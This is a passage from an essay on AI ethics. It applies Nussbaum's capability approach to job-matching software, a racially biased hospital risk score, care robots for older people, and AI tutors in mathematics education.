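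The model's main gap is that Condition 1, which forbids emptying Q*, cannot apply to people whose Q* is empty from the start. London and Heidari recognise this in a footnote and say the minimal obligation is not to impede these people's access to basic capabilities any further. Since Nussbaum thinks every nation leaves some people below a threshold, the footnote has to cover a great many cases.

Suppose an unemployed driver scores (3, 8, 7) on employment, health and play. A job-matching system finds her steady night work, and her scores change to (5, 6, 7). Her health is somewhat worse, but she now meets all three thresholds. On Stein's reading of Nussbaum, justice requires this exchange. Her total is still 18, so the sum doesn't show the improvement.

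Read strictly, the footnote would forbid the system, because it has reduced the driver's access to health. A better reading would forbid only losses that take someone below a threshold or further below one. The driver's health is still above 5, so the system would pass.

London and Heidari also have trouble explaining how the system helps the driver. Under their formal definition, a system improves a person's real freedom only if she ends up with an option that is better than one already in her Q*. The driver's Q* was empty, so the system cannot meet this definition, even though London and Heidari say that the most important benefits are those that lift someone above a threshold she could not reach before. They could correct this by adding that a person's real freedom also improves whenever an empty Q* gains an option.

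That correction would not settle a second case. Suppose the driver starts at (3, 7, 7) and the system finds her a better job with such long hours that she moves to (6, 7, 4). Her shortfall in employment is gone, but she now has one in play. Her Q* is empty before and after the move, so Condition 1 does not apply, and her total is 17 both times. The geometric mean rises from about 5.3 to 5.5, but only because it counts the gain in employment as making up for the loss in play.

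The footnote would forbid this system even on the looser reading, since it takes her below the threshold for play. That seems too strict if a score of 3 for employment means that she cannot pay her rent. Her total shortfall drops from two points to one, but counting that as an improvement assumes that a point of employment is worth a point of play, which the model was designed to avoid.

It matters whether the system is imposed on the driver or offered to her. If she can turn the job down, she can choose between (3, 7, 7) and (6, 7, 4). She is still owed a life that meets every threshold, but she can decide for herself which shortfall is worse. If a benefits office would stop her payments unless she accepted the job, she could no longer choose (3, 7, 7), and the office would have decided for her.

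In either case, Nussbaum would also ask why the driver has only these two options. London and Heidari similarly say that it is always an ethical question whether to help someone by giving her more resources, developing her abilities or changing her society. A law guaranteeing two free days a week might turn (6, 7, 4) into (5, 7, 5), which meets every threshold, without any change to the job-matching system.

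## A health risk score: gains for some patients, losses for others

The delivery driver's gains and losses were both her own, but when a hospital uses a computer score to decide who gets extra care, one patient's gain is often another's loss because the hospital has a limited number of nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used American score of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, similar tools covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

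### Why the score predicted spending

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Ideally a hospital would pick the patients who would benefit most, but that is hard to know in advance, so hospitals assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The developers used future medical spending as the measure of need. The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but excluding race, to predict what that patient's care would cost the next year.

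Spending is an imperfect substitute for need. Sick people usually cost more than healthy people, and insurers already have the bills, but a bill records only the care that someone received. A man with diabetes who can't get time off work to see a doctor will have few bills, however ill he is. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover doesn't explain the gap. Earlier research suggests that problems with transport and child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices contribute, but Obermeyer and colleagues could not separate these causes.

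### How the researchers measured the bias

The researchers studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared the number of chronic illnesses among patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

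The score predicted spending fairly for Black and white patients, but it was a biased measure of illness. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure probably overstates what a better score could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses from the same year the score was meant to predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what they were trained to predict, which gives a more realistic estimate.

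| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the number of excess illnesses among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same scores, by 84 per cent.

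Doctors had done little to correct the score. They decided which flagged patients to enrol, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9 per cent.

### Risk scores since 2019

Hospitals can now check for a bad target more easily. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the choice between predicting costs and predicting illnesses. With data from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the total available, the method could identify the target that produced the least bias.

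Predictions of cost have also improved, but this does not help if cost is the wrong target. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* compares a new model, Franklin, with the established HCC model used in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Franklin put 15.8 per cent of Black and 22.9 per cent of Hispanic members in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1 and 12.2 per cent under HCC. Franklin's figures were close to what these groups actually cost. Risk adjustment sets payments to insurers, so predicting costs accurately is a sensible aim there. But a hospital that used Franklin to choose patients for extra care would put more Black patients at the bottom of its list than if it used HCC.

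Federal law forbids hospitals to discriminate through such tools, and Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* confirms that this covers risk assessment. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. Such a search would find the 2019 score only because it used age and sex. Its racial bias came from what it was designed to predict, so removing race from medical formulas, a growing trend described in KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), would not have corrected it. A court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the US health department (HHS, 2026) says the rule's core protections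 remain in force.

Hospitals may soon get less information about the tools they buy. Developers of certified health software must currently supply an "AI model card" with details of each predictive tool, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The federal office for health technology (ASTP/ONC) proposes removing that requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Hospitals could still insist on the details in their contracts, as Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (2026) recommends. Runquist warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unfairness.

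### Ratti and Graves's capability audit

Ratti and Graves (2025) trace the score's failure to conversion factors in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. A bicycle gives someone in the Netherlands many new opportunities but is of little use in a desert without roads. Similarly, the score worked well only for people who already had access to health care, which in the United States depends on things like a steady job, insurance and living near a clinic. The developers had in effect assumed that everyone had the same access.

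Their audit covers which conversion factors people must have to benefit from an AI tool, and how the tool's design handles information and assumptions about those factors. The first question requires philosophy and social research, and the second requires a technical inspection.

An auditor of the risk score would need to ask the first question twice. A patient needs transport and free time for her illness to show up in the bills, and she may need other things, such as a phone on which a nurse can reach her, to benefit from a place in the programme. Correcting the target deals only with the first problem. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) describes a similar gap in hiring. A recruitment website could send blind applicants a fair share of its skills tests, but this would be little help if the tests didn't work with software that reads screens aloud.

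The audit has four steps. First, the developers document how they built the tool. A search program then flags the passages relevant to conversion factors, and internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, study them. Finally, the auditors meet the developers, perhaps in a workshop, to discuss how to change the design.

Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose each patient's meals based on their health records. An auditor might notice that the company assumes every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which a homeless patient does not. The developers might leave out scanned records because they contain more errors, and so exclude patients from poorly served areas. A gap in a patient's blood sugar results could mean that she couldn't get to the clinic, or that she was carefully testing herself at home. Each finding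 would give the developers something they could change. But Ratti and Graves don't try the audit on a real product, and a company's own auditors may struggle to insist on an expensive change.

### What a ten-capability audit would add

Ratti and Graves say that Nussbaum allows no trade-off among the ten central capabilities, but they examine only health to keep their illustration simple. That is reasonable in an example, but a real audit of health alone could not detect a trade-off between health and another capability. If a woman who used to cook and eat with her sister now ate a delivered meal by herself, the audit would record only her better blood sugar. She would probably still be well above the threshold for affiliation, but if she fell below it, her better health could not make up for that.

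The risk score can also affect practical reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), on AI in the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, argues that patients and doctors too often cannot see how a system works or why it led to a decision. A patient who doesn't know about the score can't point out that it is wrong. One hidden score is unlikely to take her below the threshold for practical reason if she can ask her doctor about the programme and get a proper answer. The problem is more serious if she depends on the programme, loses her place and can't find anyone to explain why.

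Ratti and Graves partly allow for this, since they define health capability as the opportunity to exercise personal responsibility in health matters. But that opportunity doesn't include a say in how hospitals choose and run their tools. Having such a say comes closer to Nussbaum's capability of control over one's environment. In KFF's podcast *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities these tools serve should help govern them. The audit's final workshop would be an obvious place to include patients, though Ratti and Graves describe it as a meeting between auditors and developers.

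The best reason for a wider audit is that Nussbaum's capability of affiliation includes protection from racial discrimination. A hospital could have enough places to bring every patient up to the health threshold and still make Black patients wait longer than equally sick white patients. It would pass an audit that checked only the health threshold, but it should fail an audit of affiliation, because the threshold for affiliation requires equality.

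### Can a higher average justify the score?

Suppose the programme has one free place and two patients, Ann and Ruth, who could take it. On a health scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5, it would raise Ann from 6 to 9 or Ruth from 3 to 5. Choosing Ann produces the higher average, but on Nussbaum's theory the place should go to Ruth, because she would otherwise stay below the threshold.

Few of the hospital's real choices were so clear, because white patients at the cut-off had nearly four chronic illnesses each, and many of them were probably below any reasonable health threshold too. If a hospital filled 1,000 places using the retrained models, changing the target from total cost to illnesses would raise the number of Black patients from 141 to 267 and reduce the number of white patients by 126. As in the earlier example of the four patients, some sick people would still go without help,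 even with a better score.

The cost score was nevertheless hard to defend under any sensible rule. It left out sicker people, so it did not favour the worst-off. There is also no evidence that it raised the average benefit, since the group it selected accounted for a smaller share of all chronic illnesses than the group selected by predicted illness. Even a hospital concerned only with saving money might have done better to predict avoidable costs, because Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises.

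However, the study did not measure how much the programme helped each patient. If moderately ill patients gained more from it than very ill ones, a score that accurately predicted benefit could favour Ann over Ruth. Nussbaum's objection would then apply even to a score with no racial bias.

### Making patients worse off and failing to help them

A patient whom the score did not flag for the programme usually kept the care she already had. Ratti and Graves say that the score restricted the health capability of such patients. That is true compared with a fairer score, but she may have lost nothing compared with having no programme. If she lost nothing, London and Heidari's Condition 1 would not protect her, because it preserves only what people had before.

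Other patients could end up worse off. If the programme took its nurses and appointments from the ordinary clinic, everyone else would wait longer. A hospital that changed its score might also drop enrolled patients who had come to rely on the help. That would damage their capability security, so it would be better to let them finish and use the new score only for new places.

Under Nussbaum's theory, a government owes people certain capabilities even if it has taken nothing from them. The Indian girl has a claim to schooling even if no official ever closed her school, and a patient below the health threshold likewise has a claim to care. The difference between taking something away and failing to provide it matters more in deciding what the software company owes. The company did not make anyone ill and has no duty to provide every patient with a nurse, but if it sells a forecast of spending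 as a guide to medical need, it shares responsibility with the hospital for the people the forecast misjudges.

### When places are scarce

Only 1.3 per cent of the observations in the study came from people enrolled in the programme. With so few places, a hospital can choose a sicker patient over another without wronging the one it turns down, but it owes her reasons that it could honestly give her. Her low costs last year are not a good reason to refuse her help if they were low because she couldn't get to the clinic. If transport is her main problem, a lift to the clinic might do more for her than a place in the programme, and cost less.

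Ratti and Graves suggest using thresholds to limit what an AI tool may optimise. In their meals example, the company could first ensure that everyone had one nutritious meal a day. With 600 patients and 1,000 meals a day, it would set aside 600 and use the model to send the other 400 where they would do the most good. The company can still raise the average this way, once everyone has the minimum. With only 500 meals, it could not meet the minimum and would have to ration them.

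## Care robots for older people: safety and independence against human contact and privacy

A care robot can help and harm the same person, whereas a hospital short of nurses has to choose between patients. The robot may let an older woman get out of bed safely but also give her carers a reason to visit less often. In *Robots and Human Dignity*, Sharkey (2014) imagines an old lady who has had no human visitors for days. A robot brings her a meal, tries to chat about the weather and urges her to eat it all. The woman then goes back to stroking a robot seal, which she says at least gives her life some meaning. She has enough to eat, but her capability for affiliation is almost certainly below Nussbaum's threshold.

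Philosophers have applied Nussbaum's list to care robots since about 2009. Not all of them have kept her ban on trade-offs.

### The list as a test of good care

In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, Coeckelbergh (2009) uses the ten capabilities as criteria for good care. He argues that principles such as autonomy and consent rule out some bad treatment but give little guidance on what good care is. He has no general objection to robots, even as replacements for people, and would judge each machine and each task separately. He also warns against holding robots to a standard that human carers don't meet. Much human care is hurried routine, and he thinks being treated like a thing is arguably less degrading when a machine does it than when a person does. But he lets carers and patients balance the criteria against other principles, which Nussbaum would not accept if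 it left someone below the threshold for a capability.

Pearson and Borenstein (2013) are also hopeful, arguing that robots could support the capability to play. Their earlier work explored how robots might give more freedom to both carers and the people they look after. *Carebots and Caregivers* adds that looking after someone can be morally valuable to the carer, who may therefore lose something when a robot takes over.

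Sharkey concludes that some robots, used sensitively, can give frail people more of the central capabilities. She doubts that Nussbaum's list suits old age, because it gives the right to seek employment the same weight as every other item. This objection is weak, since a retired woman loses nothing by being free to look for a job. More seriously, Sharkey expects disability to force older people into trade-offs between capabilities. She thinks Nussbaum moved towards accepting such trade-offs when she adopted the idea of fertile functionings, but Nussbaum uses that idea only to decide what to provide first.

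In *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, Jecker (2021) makes the strongest case for robots. She argues that respect for dignity requires reasonable efforts to bring everyone up to a minimum of each central capability. Some older people have no other way to reach it, so societies may one day have to offer them robots. A "carebot" would help with washing, dressing and moving about, and a "friendbot" would also provide company. She makes a similar case for sex robots.

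### Three kinds of robot

Sharkey sorts care robots by whether they give physical help, monitor people or keep them company. The table summarises the main effects she identifies.

| Kind of robot | Example | What it may raise | What it may lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical help | A powered suit that helps someone walk | Bodily integrity, through freedom of movement; affiliation, if she can go out to see people | Affiliation, if fewer carers come; self-respect, if a machine handles her like an object |
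| Monitoring | A mobile robot that detects falls and makes video calls | Bodily health; affiliation, through calls | Privacy; freedom of movement; visits in person |
| Company | A robot seal or dog | Play; emotions; affiliation, if it gets people talking | Affiliation, if others assume she has company; self-respect, if she feels humiliated |

A gain in one capability can lead to a gain in another. If the powered suit lets a woman walk to her friend's flat, better mobility gives her more company. If her friends have all died, she can walk further than before and still see nobody. Under non-substitution, her new mobility does nothing to meet her need for human contact.

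### What happens to the time a robot saves

Suppose a care worker visits a man three times a day for half an hour each time, and spends 20 minutes of each visit lifting and washing him. Then a robot takes over that work. If the care worker still comes for the full 90 minutes, they have an extra hour a day to talk. If the agency cuts the visits to one a day, he sees another person for only 30 minutes a day.

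Coeckelbergh points out that robots could take over routine tasks and leave carers more time for personal attention. But Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In the hands of machines?* that pressure to save money would most likely reduce the human contact that older people have, even if the robots worked well. An isolated person may look forward to seeing the cleaner, so even a robot vacuum cleaner could leave her with less company.

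Both outcomes are possible, and records of visits before and after a robot arrived would show which had happened in a particular home. Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction is more worrying because a manager with a budget usually decides how to use the saved time. Pareto and Coeckelbergh also argue that the ethics of social robots has focused too much on the individual. For example, a woman may be delighted with her robot but have no say in whether the agency cancels her visits.

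Nussbaum's theory allows some cuts to care visits. The man may stay well above the threshold for affiliation with one visit a day if he has a large family nearby. But if the care worker is the only person he sees, the cut may take him below it, and safer lifting would not make that just. The agency could avoid this by guaranteeing a minimum amount of human contact in its contract before it counts any savings.

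Losing human contact may also undo some of a care robot's health benefits. Jecker cites a 2020 report by the US National Academies that linked isolation and loneliness in older people to a 50 per cent higher rate of dementia and a 32 per cent higher rate of stroke. Illness also keeps people at home, so these figures don't show how much of the extra illness isolation causes. Even so, an agency that bought a robot only for safety would have good reason to check how often its clients saw other people.

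The carer's capabilities count too, because Nussbaum's principle of each person as an end applies to the carer as much as to the person cared for. In another of Jecker's cases, Adolfo, a frail man of 94 in southern Italy, depends on a daughter who has just taken a job. A robot that helped him wash and dress could let her keep the job and still visit him in the evening.

### Studies of the Paro seal

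Paro is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It moves, blinks and makes seal noises when someone strokes it, and its inventor designed it mainly for people with dementia. In *The Paro seal robot*, Sharkey and Wood review the early research, much of it by the inventor and his colleagues. They find clearer evidence in two controlled studies.

In one of these, Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to group sessions with Paro or to other activities, such as bingo, crafts and bus trips. Loneliness scores fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group. Residents also talked to each other more when Paro was in the room than when the home's real dog was there or when neither was. In the other study, Moyle and colleagues had people with moderate to severe dementia attend both Paro sessions and a reading group, in random order. Paro significantly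 improved their quality of life.

An earlier study by Kidd, Taggart and Turkle helps separate the robot's effect from the novelty of a furry toy. In regular sessions with 23 residents of two nursing homes, they compared a working Paro with one that was switched off and with no Paro at all. The working robot led to more social interaction.

These results are some evidence that a robot pet need not replace human company, since the residents interacted more with each other. But the studies were small, and in all three the residents met Paro in a group. An activities organiser ran Robinson's sessions. Sharkey and Wood say it isn't clear what good the robot would do someone left alone with it, like the old lady with the tray of food.

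Some critics think robot pets are demeaning, or that people benefit from them only by deceiving themselves. The second charge is doubtful for at least one man with dementia whom Sharkey saw. He enjoyed stroking Paro and talked about pets he had owned, but he also told it that "whoever made you was very clever". Sharkey and Wood conclude that the likely benefits justify the risks for now. Sharkey's own paper suggests that health and social benefits might justify some loss of dignity in other people's eyes. Nussbaum would instead say that if care workers laugh at a woman for cuddling a robot, the home should deal with the care workers, because it owes her protection from humiliation.

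Robot pets also show why Nussbaum keeps the capabilities separate. Jecker cites research in which robotic and living dogs reduced loneliness equally well in care homes. But Nussbaum's list includes living in a caring relation with animals, so if a home replaces its dog with a robot, a resident who loves dogs loses some of that capability even if her loneliness score stays the same.

### Monitoring, privacy and the freedom to leave

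Privacy is not one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, but Sharkey derives it from the social bases of self-respect, which are part of affiliation. This derivation seems right for a camera in the bathroom. Nussbaum's tenth capability also gives some support, since it includes freedom from unwarranted search.

Coeckelbergh replies that human care is hardly private, since a nurse may have to wash a patient. He also says it isn't clear why privacy should come first if constant monitoring greatly lengthens someone's life and puts her back in touch with her family. He is right that privacy doesn't always take priority, but a camera keeps watching after a nurse would have left. The benefit may also go to someone else. If a son watches his mother on his phone mainly to ease his own worry, she loses privacy for his benefit, and she should decide whether to allow it.

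Sharkey describes a harder case, in which a robot follows a person with mild dementia when she leaves the house. It might alert her carers if she goes out at night, or stop her from leaving. This limits her freedom of movement, but it may let her go on living at home. Sharkey presents this as a trade-off, but whether it is one depends on what would happen without the robot. If she would otherwise be in a locked care home, the robot gives her more freedom of movement as well as more independence. If a neighbour would otherwise walk with her, the robot takes some freedom away.

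Nussbaum requires laws that burden religion to use the least restrictive means, and the same requirement would be useful here. A robot that calls a carer restricts the woman less than one that blocks the door, so blocking the door needs a separate justification, such as a busy road outside and nobody close enough to reach her in time.

### Capability sensitive design

Engineers can sometimes remove a conflict between capabilities before anyone has to choose between them. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (Jacobs, 2020) combines Nussbaum's list with value sensitive design, an established method for building ethical considerations into technology. Designers first choose the relevant capabilities, identify the people affected and work out which conversion factors those people need. They check these choices with them, then turn each capability into a norm and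 each norm into a technical requirement, and test prototypes.

Jacobs's example is a therapy chatbot. Users should be able to talk in confidence for the sake of affiliation, so the designers encrypt the conversations. Professionals should be able to step in during a crisis for the sake of health, which would require them to read the conversations. Jacobs accepts Nussbaum's view that neither capability can make up for the other. She adopts the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's proposal to set a threshold for each capability and look for a design that meets them all. The chatbot could keep its encryption and add a panic button, or ask each user at the start for an emergency contact.

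Her solution still involves a loss, because a user in crisis may not press the button and full monitoring might catch more emergencies. A care robot that analysed its video internally and sent out a picture only after detecting a fall could also miss some. Suppose it detected 19 falls in 20, while a person watching the video would notice all 20. The older woman would give up a little safety for a great deal of privacy, which could be acceptable on Nussbaum's theory if both stayed above their thresholds. Jacobs admits she has no satisfying way to determine when a design is good enough.

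Few robot researchers seem to start from capabilities. In *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, Williams and Wen (2021) read the 17 research papers from a 2020 meeting on AI and human-robot interaction. By their generous count, only five engaged with any of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Four concerned affiliation and three concerned bodily health. Most of the other papers pursued aims such as explainability or trustworthiness without saying whom these aims would help.

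Nussbaum's list may also miss things that carers and older people care about. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots (2026)* combines it with care ethics, which emphasises relationships and dependence, on the grounds that a single theory overlooks some of the values people express. Sparrow and Sparrow would go further and make the ethics of care robots depend partly on whether older people want them after discussing the matter. Such discussions could also reveal which losses people mind most. But a well-designed robot cannot stop a manager from cancelling visits, so the people consulted would also need some say over staffing.

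### When there are almost no visits to lose

Jecker describes Li Wei, an 81-year-old who lives alone in a Hong Kong high-rise. His wife died seven years ago, and most of his old friends rarely go out or have moved into care homes. His daughter is his main visitor, but she has come less often since the birth of her second child, who is disabled and needs intensive support. Jecker thinks a friendbot could support his life, health, emotions, affiliation and play. According to the baseline argument, the robot also seems to take nothing from him, because he already had few visitors.

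This reasoning is sound as long as the robot does not reduce the human contact Li Wei already has. When the pandemic closed care homes to all visitors, as *You've got a friend in me (2020)* describes, there were no visits for a robot to displace. Li Wei's daughter still visits sometimes. If she hears that the robot makes him laugh and takes him for walks, she may decide he can manage another fortnight without her. Sharkey reports a similar worry, that people may visit their parents less if they can check on them through a robot. Someone would therefore have to track how often he has visitors after the robot arrives.

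It is less clear that the robot gives him affiliation. Jecker defines affiliation as living "for and in relation to others" and argues that a robot can be one of those others. She points out that people have valuable relationships with pets and babies, which cannot fully return their care, and thinks it hardly matters whether the robot counts as a real friend if it improves his life. But Nussbaum's definition of affiliation refers to concern for "other human beings", and she lists relations with animals separately. A man with no human company would therefore still be below the threshold for affiliation, even if he had a cat or a robot that he loved.

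The robot could still help with other capabilities. Nussbaum's definition of emotions includes attachments to things as well as people, and playing cards with a robot may be real play. So Jecker has a good argument for offering Li Wei a friendbot, but not for saying that it would meet his need for human company.

Coeckelbergh reaches a similar conclusion with an imaginary "Care Experience Machine", which gives patients the experience of receiving all the care they need with no human involvement. Most people would object to plugging patients into it. Coeckelbergh finds it hard to explain exactly why, but he prefers to say that care must restore real capabilities and not just the feeling of having them. He accepts virtual experiences as a means to that end. A robot that persuaded Li Wei to join a card club would meet this standard more easily than one that made him content to stay indoors.

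Jecker, discussing the National Academies report, distinguishes isolation, which is having little contact with other people, from loneliness, which is the unpleasant feeling of wanting more. A robot could make Li Wei much less lonely and leave him just as isolated. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults Using the LOVOT* cites research in which healthy older adults who regularly used animatronic pets said they felt less lonely. That relief is valuable, and it would be cruel to withhold it until someone had found him better company. But it also makes his isolation easier to overlook. A council that measured only loneliness might take him off the list for a volunteer visitor as soon as the robot cheered him up. On Nussbaum's view, people's adapted preferences don't settle what they are owed, so Li Wei would still have a claim to human company even if he had stopped asking for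 it.

Li Wei has few visitors because his daughter spends her time caring for a child who needs intensive support. Paid help for the child might free her to visit him. Jecker's argument applies to people who have no other way to reach the minimum, and Li Wei may lack another way only because nobody has paid for it. Jecker replies to critics that ageing societies will not have enough human carers, and that recruiting them from poorer countries often leads to exploitation and leaves those countries short of carers. These are strong reasons to let robots do the lifting and washing, but weaker reasons to think that nobody in Hong Kong could visit Li Wei for an hour a week.

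### If the maker ends the service

Suppose Li Wei accepts the robot, which also reminds him to take his pills and calls for help if he falls. Three years later the company switches off the servers that run it. By then he may have cancelled his old alarm pendant and lost the habit of keeping track of his pills, and his daughter may be visiting even less, which would leave him worse off than before the robot came.

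His opportunities were never secure in Nussbaum's sense, even when the robot worked perfectly. He depended on a company that could withdraw at any time, much as Vasanti had depended on her brothers. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of ending the service each year, the robot would have a 59 per cent chance of still running after five years. A ten-week trial could show a large benefit without measuring this risk.

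If the service ended, Li Wei could get another pendant, given enough notice, but a companion that had learned his favourite songs would be harder to replace, and he might grieve for it. Jecker suggests making friendbots in limited editions, or even one of a kind, to answer the complaint that they are less valuable than people because they are replaceable. That would make losing the companion worse for Li Wei. A sudden failure is also physically dangerous when a robot lifts people, and Sparrow and Sparrow observe that a robot that broke down while helping someone would be worse than no help at all.

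Jecker considers the worry that a company might design a carebot to keep its owner dependent, and recommends regulation. Safety rules alone would not ensure that the company kept the robot's servers running. A buyer could insist that fall detection and reminders work without an internet connection, and that the company give a year's notice before shutting the servers down and help to pay for a replacement. Li Wei could not negotiate such terms himself, but a health service buying thousands of robots could. If the health service gave him the robot in place of regular checks by a nurse, it would have to restore those checks when the robot stopped working, whatever its contract with the company said.

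## AI tutors: better marks now against learning to think

Li Wei could lose the habit of keeping track of his pills once a robot did it for him, but he had spent a lifetime learning to look after himself. A girl who has a chatbot do her algebra may never learn it. She gets better marks this week but may reason less well later as a result. This is a trade-off between the present and the future within one life, and Nussbaum allows it less for children than for adults.

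### The experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) measured both sides of this trade-off among nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic at the board, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one from the practice.

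The groups differed only in how they practised. One group had textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and looked the same on screen, but teachers had given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. It was instructed to ask what the pupil had tried, offer as small a hint as possible and never give the full solution. If a pupil didn't know how to start finding a line parallel to another, GPT Tutor would ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

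The table gives the results out of 100, based on an earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The last column shows a pupil's mark if practice and exam counted equally.

| What pupils had during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT Base (plain chatbot) | 42.1 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| GPT Tutor (guarded) | 64.5 | 31.7 | 48.1 |

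Pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those with textbooks alone, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils who used GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Both practice and exam counted towards the pupils' real grades. If the two had equal weight, the plain chatbot would have raised a pupil's mark from 30.3 to 34.4, although she had learned less.

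Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had.

Pupils mostly used the plain chatbot to get answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it ten times for each practice problem, the chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Pupils also missed simple arithmetic errors that they should have been able to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were simply copying. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but pupils can copy a correct answer just as easily.

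### What a correct answer shows

Solving a problem is a functioning, and teachers usually treat it as evidence of ability. Nussbaum similarly infers from Gujarat's high turnout that people there are able to vote, and she says capabilities are hard to measure any other way. An AI tutor weakens this inference because a pupil can hand in a correct solution without the internal capability to produce it. In Turkey, pupils who used the plain chatbot did better at solving problems during practice but ended up with a weaker internal capability than pupils who used textbooks.

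A pupil with a chatbot can solve more problems than a pupil without one, and someone might argue that only this combined capability matters, just as we let a short-sighted man wear his glasses when we test whether he can read. This is a fair point about some skills. A bookkeeper who has forgotten long division, for example, has lost little. But a pupil needs some algebra to tell whether a chatbot's solution is correct, whereas the man can see for himself whether his glasses work. Nussbaum also values more than correct answers. Her fourth capability is about using one's own mind, and she counts basic mathematics and science as part of the education this requires.

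### Trials that found learning gains

Dolan (2026) notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the Turkish experiment covered only one subject in one school, when chatbots were new, and measured only short-term results. In other trials, AI helped people learn, sometimes with no special safeguards.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some students use ordinary AI tools. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on average than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. That gain of 0.28 standard deviations is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later, the students who had used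 AI were still 3.9 points ahead.

How the students used AI seems to explain much of the difference from Turkey. Most of those who used it asked for explanations and did their own writing, and only 9 per cent mainly had it do the work. That 9 per cent got higher ratings for their essays on the day, but the advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. The students chose how to use the tool, so those who let it write may also have been less interested in the topic.

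In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues tested 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England three days after they had studied two texts. Pupils remembered and understood more if they took notes, with or without a chatbot, than if they used the chatbot alone. Yet most preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. Since no group only read the texts, the experiment can't show whether using the chatbot was better than just reading.

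Longer trials in ordinary schools have found smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who could use Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach them and withhold answers, gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in mathematics. Practising on Khan Academy, the website that hosts Khanmigo, produces a similar gain, so the AI may have added little. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial in English science lessons, found a much larger gain of 0.33 standard deviations, but nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test. More pupils dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

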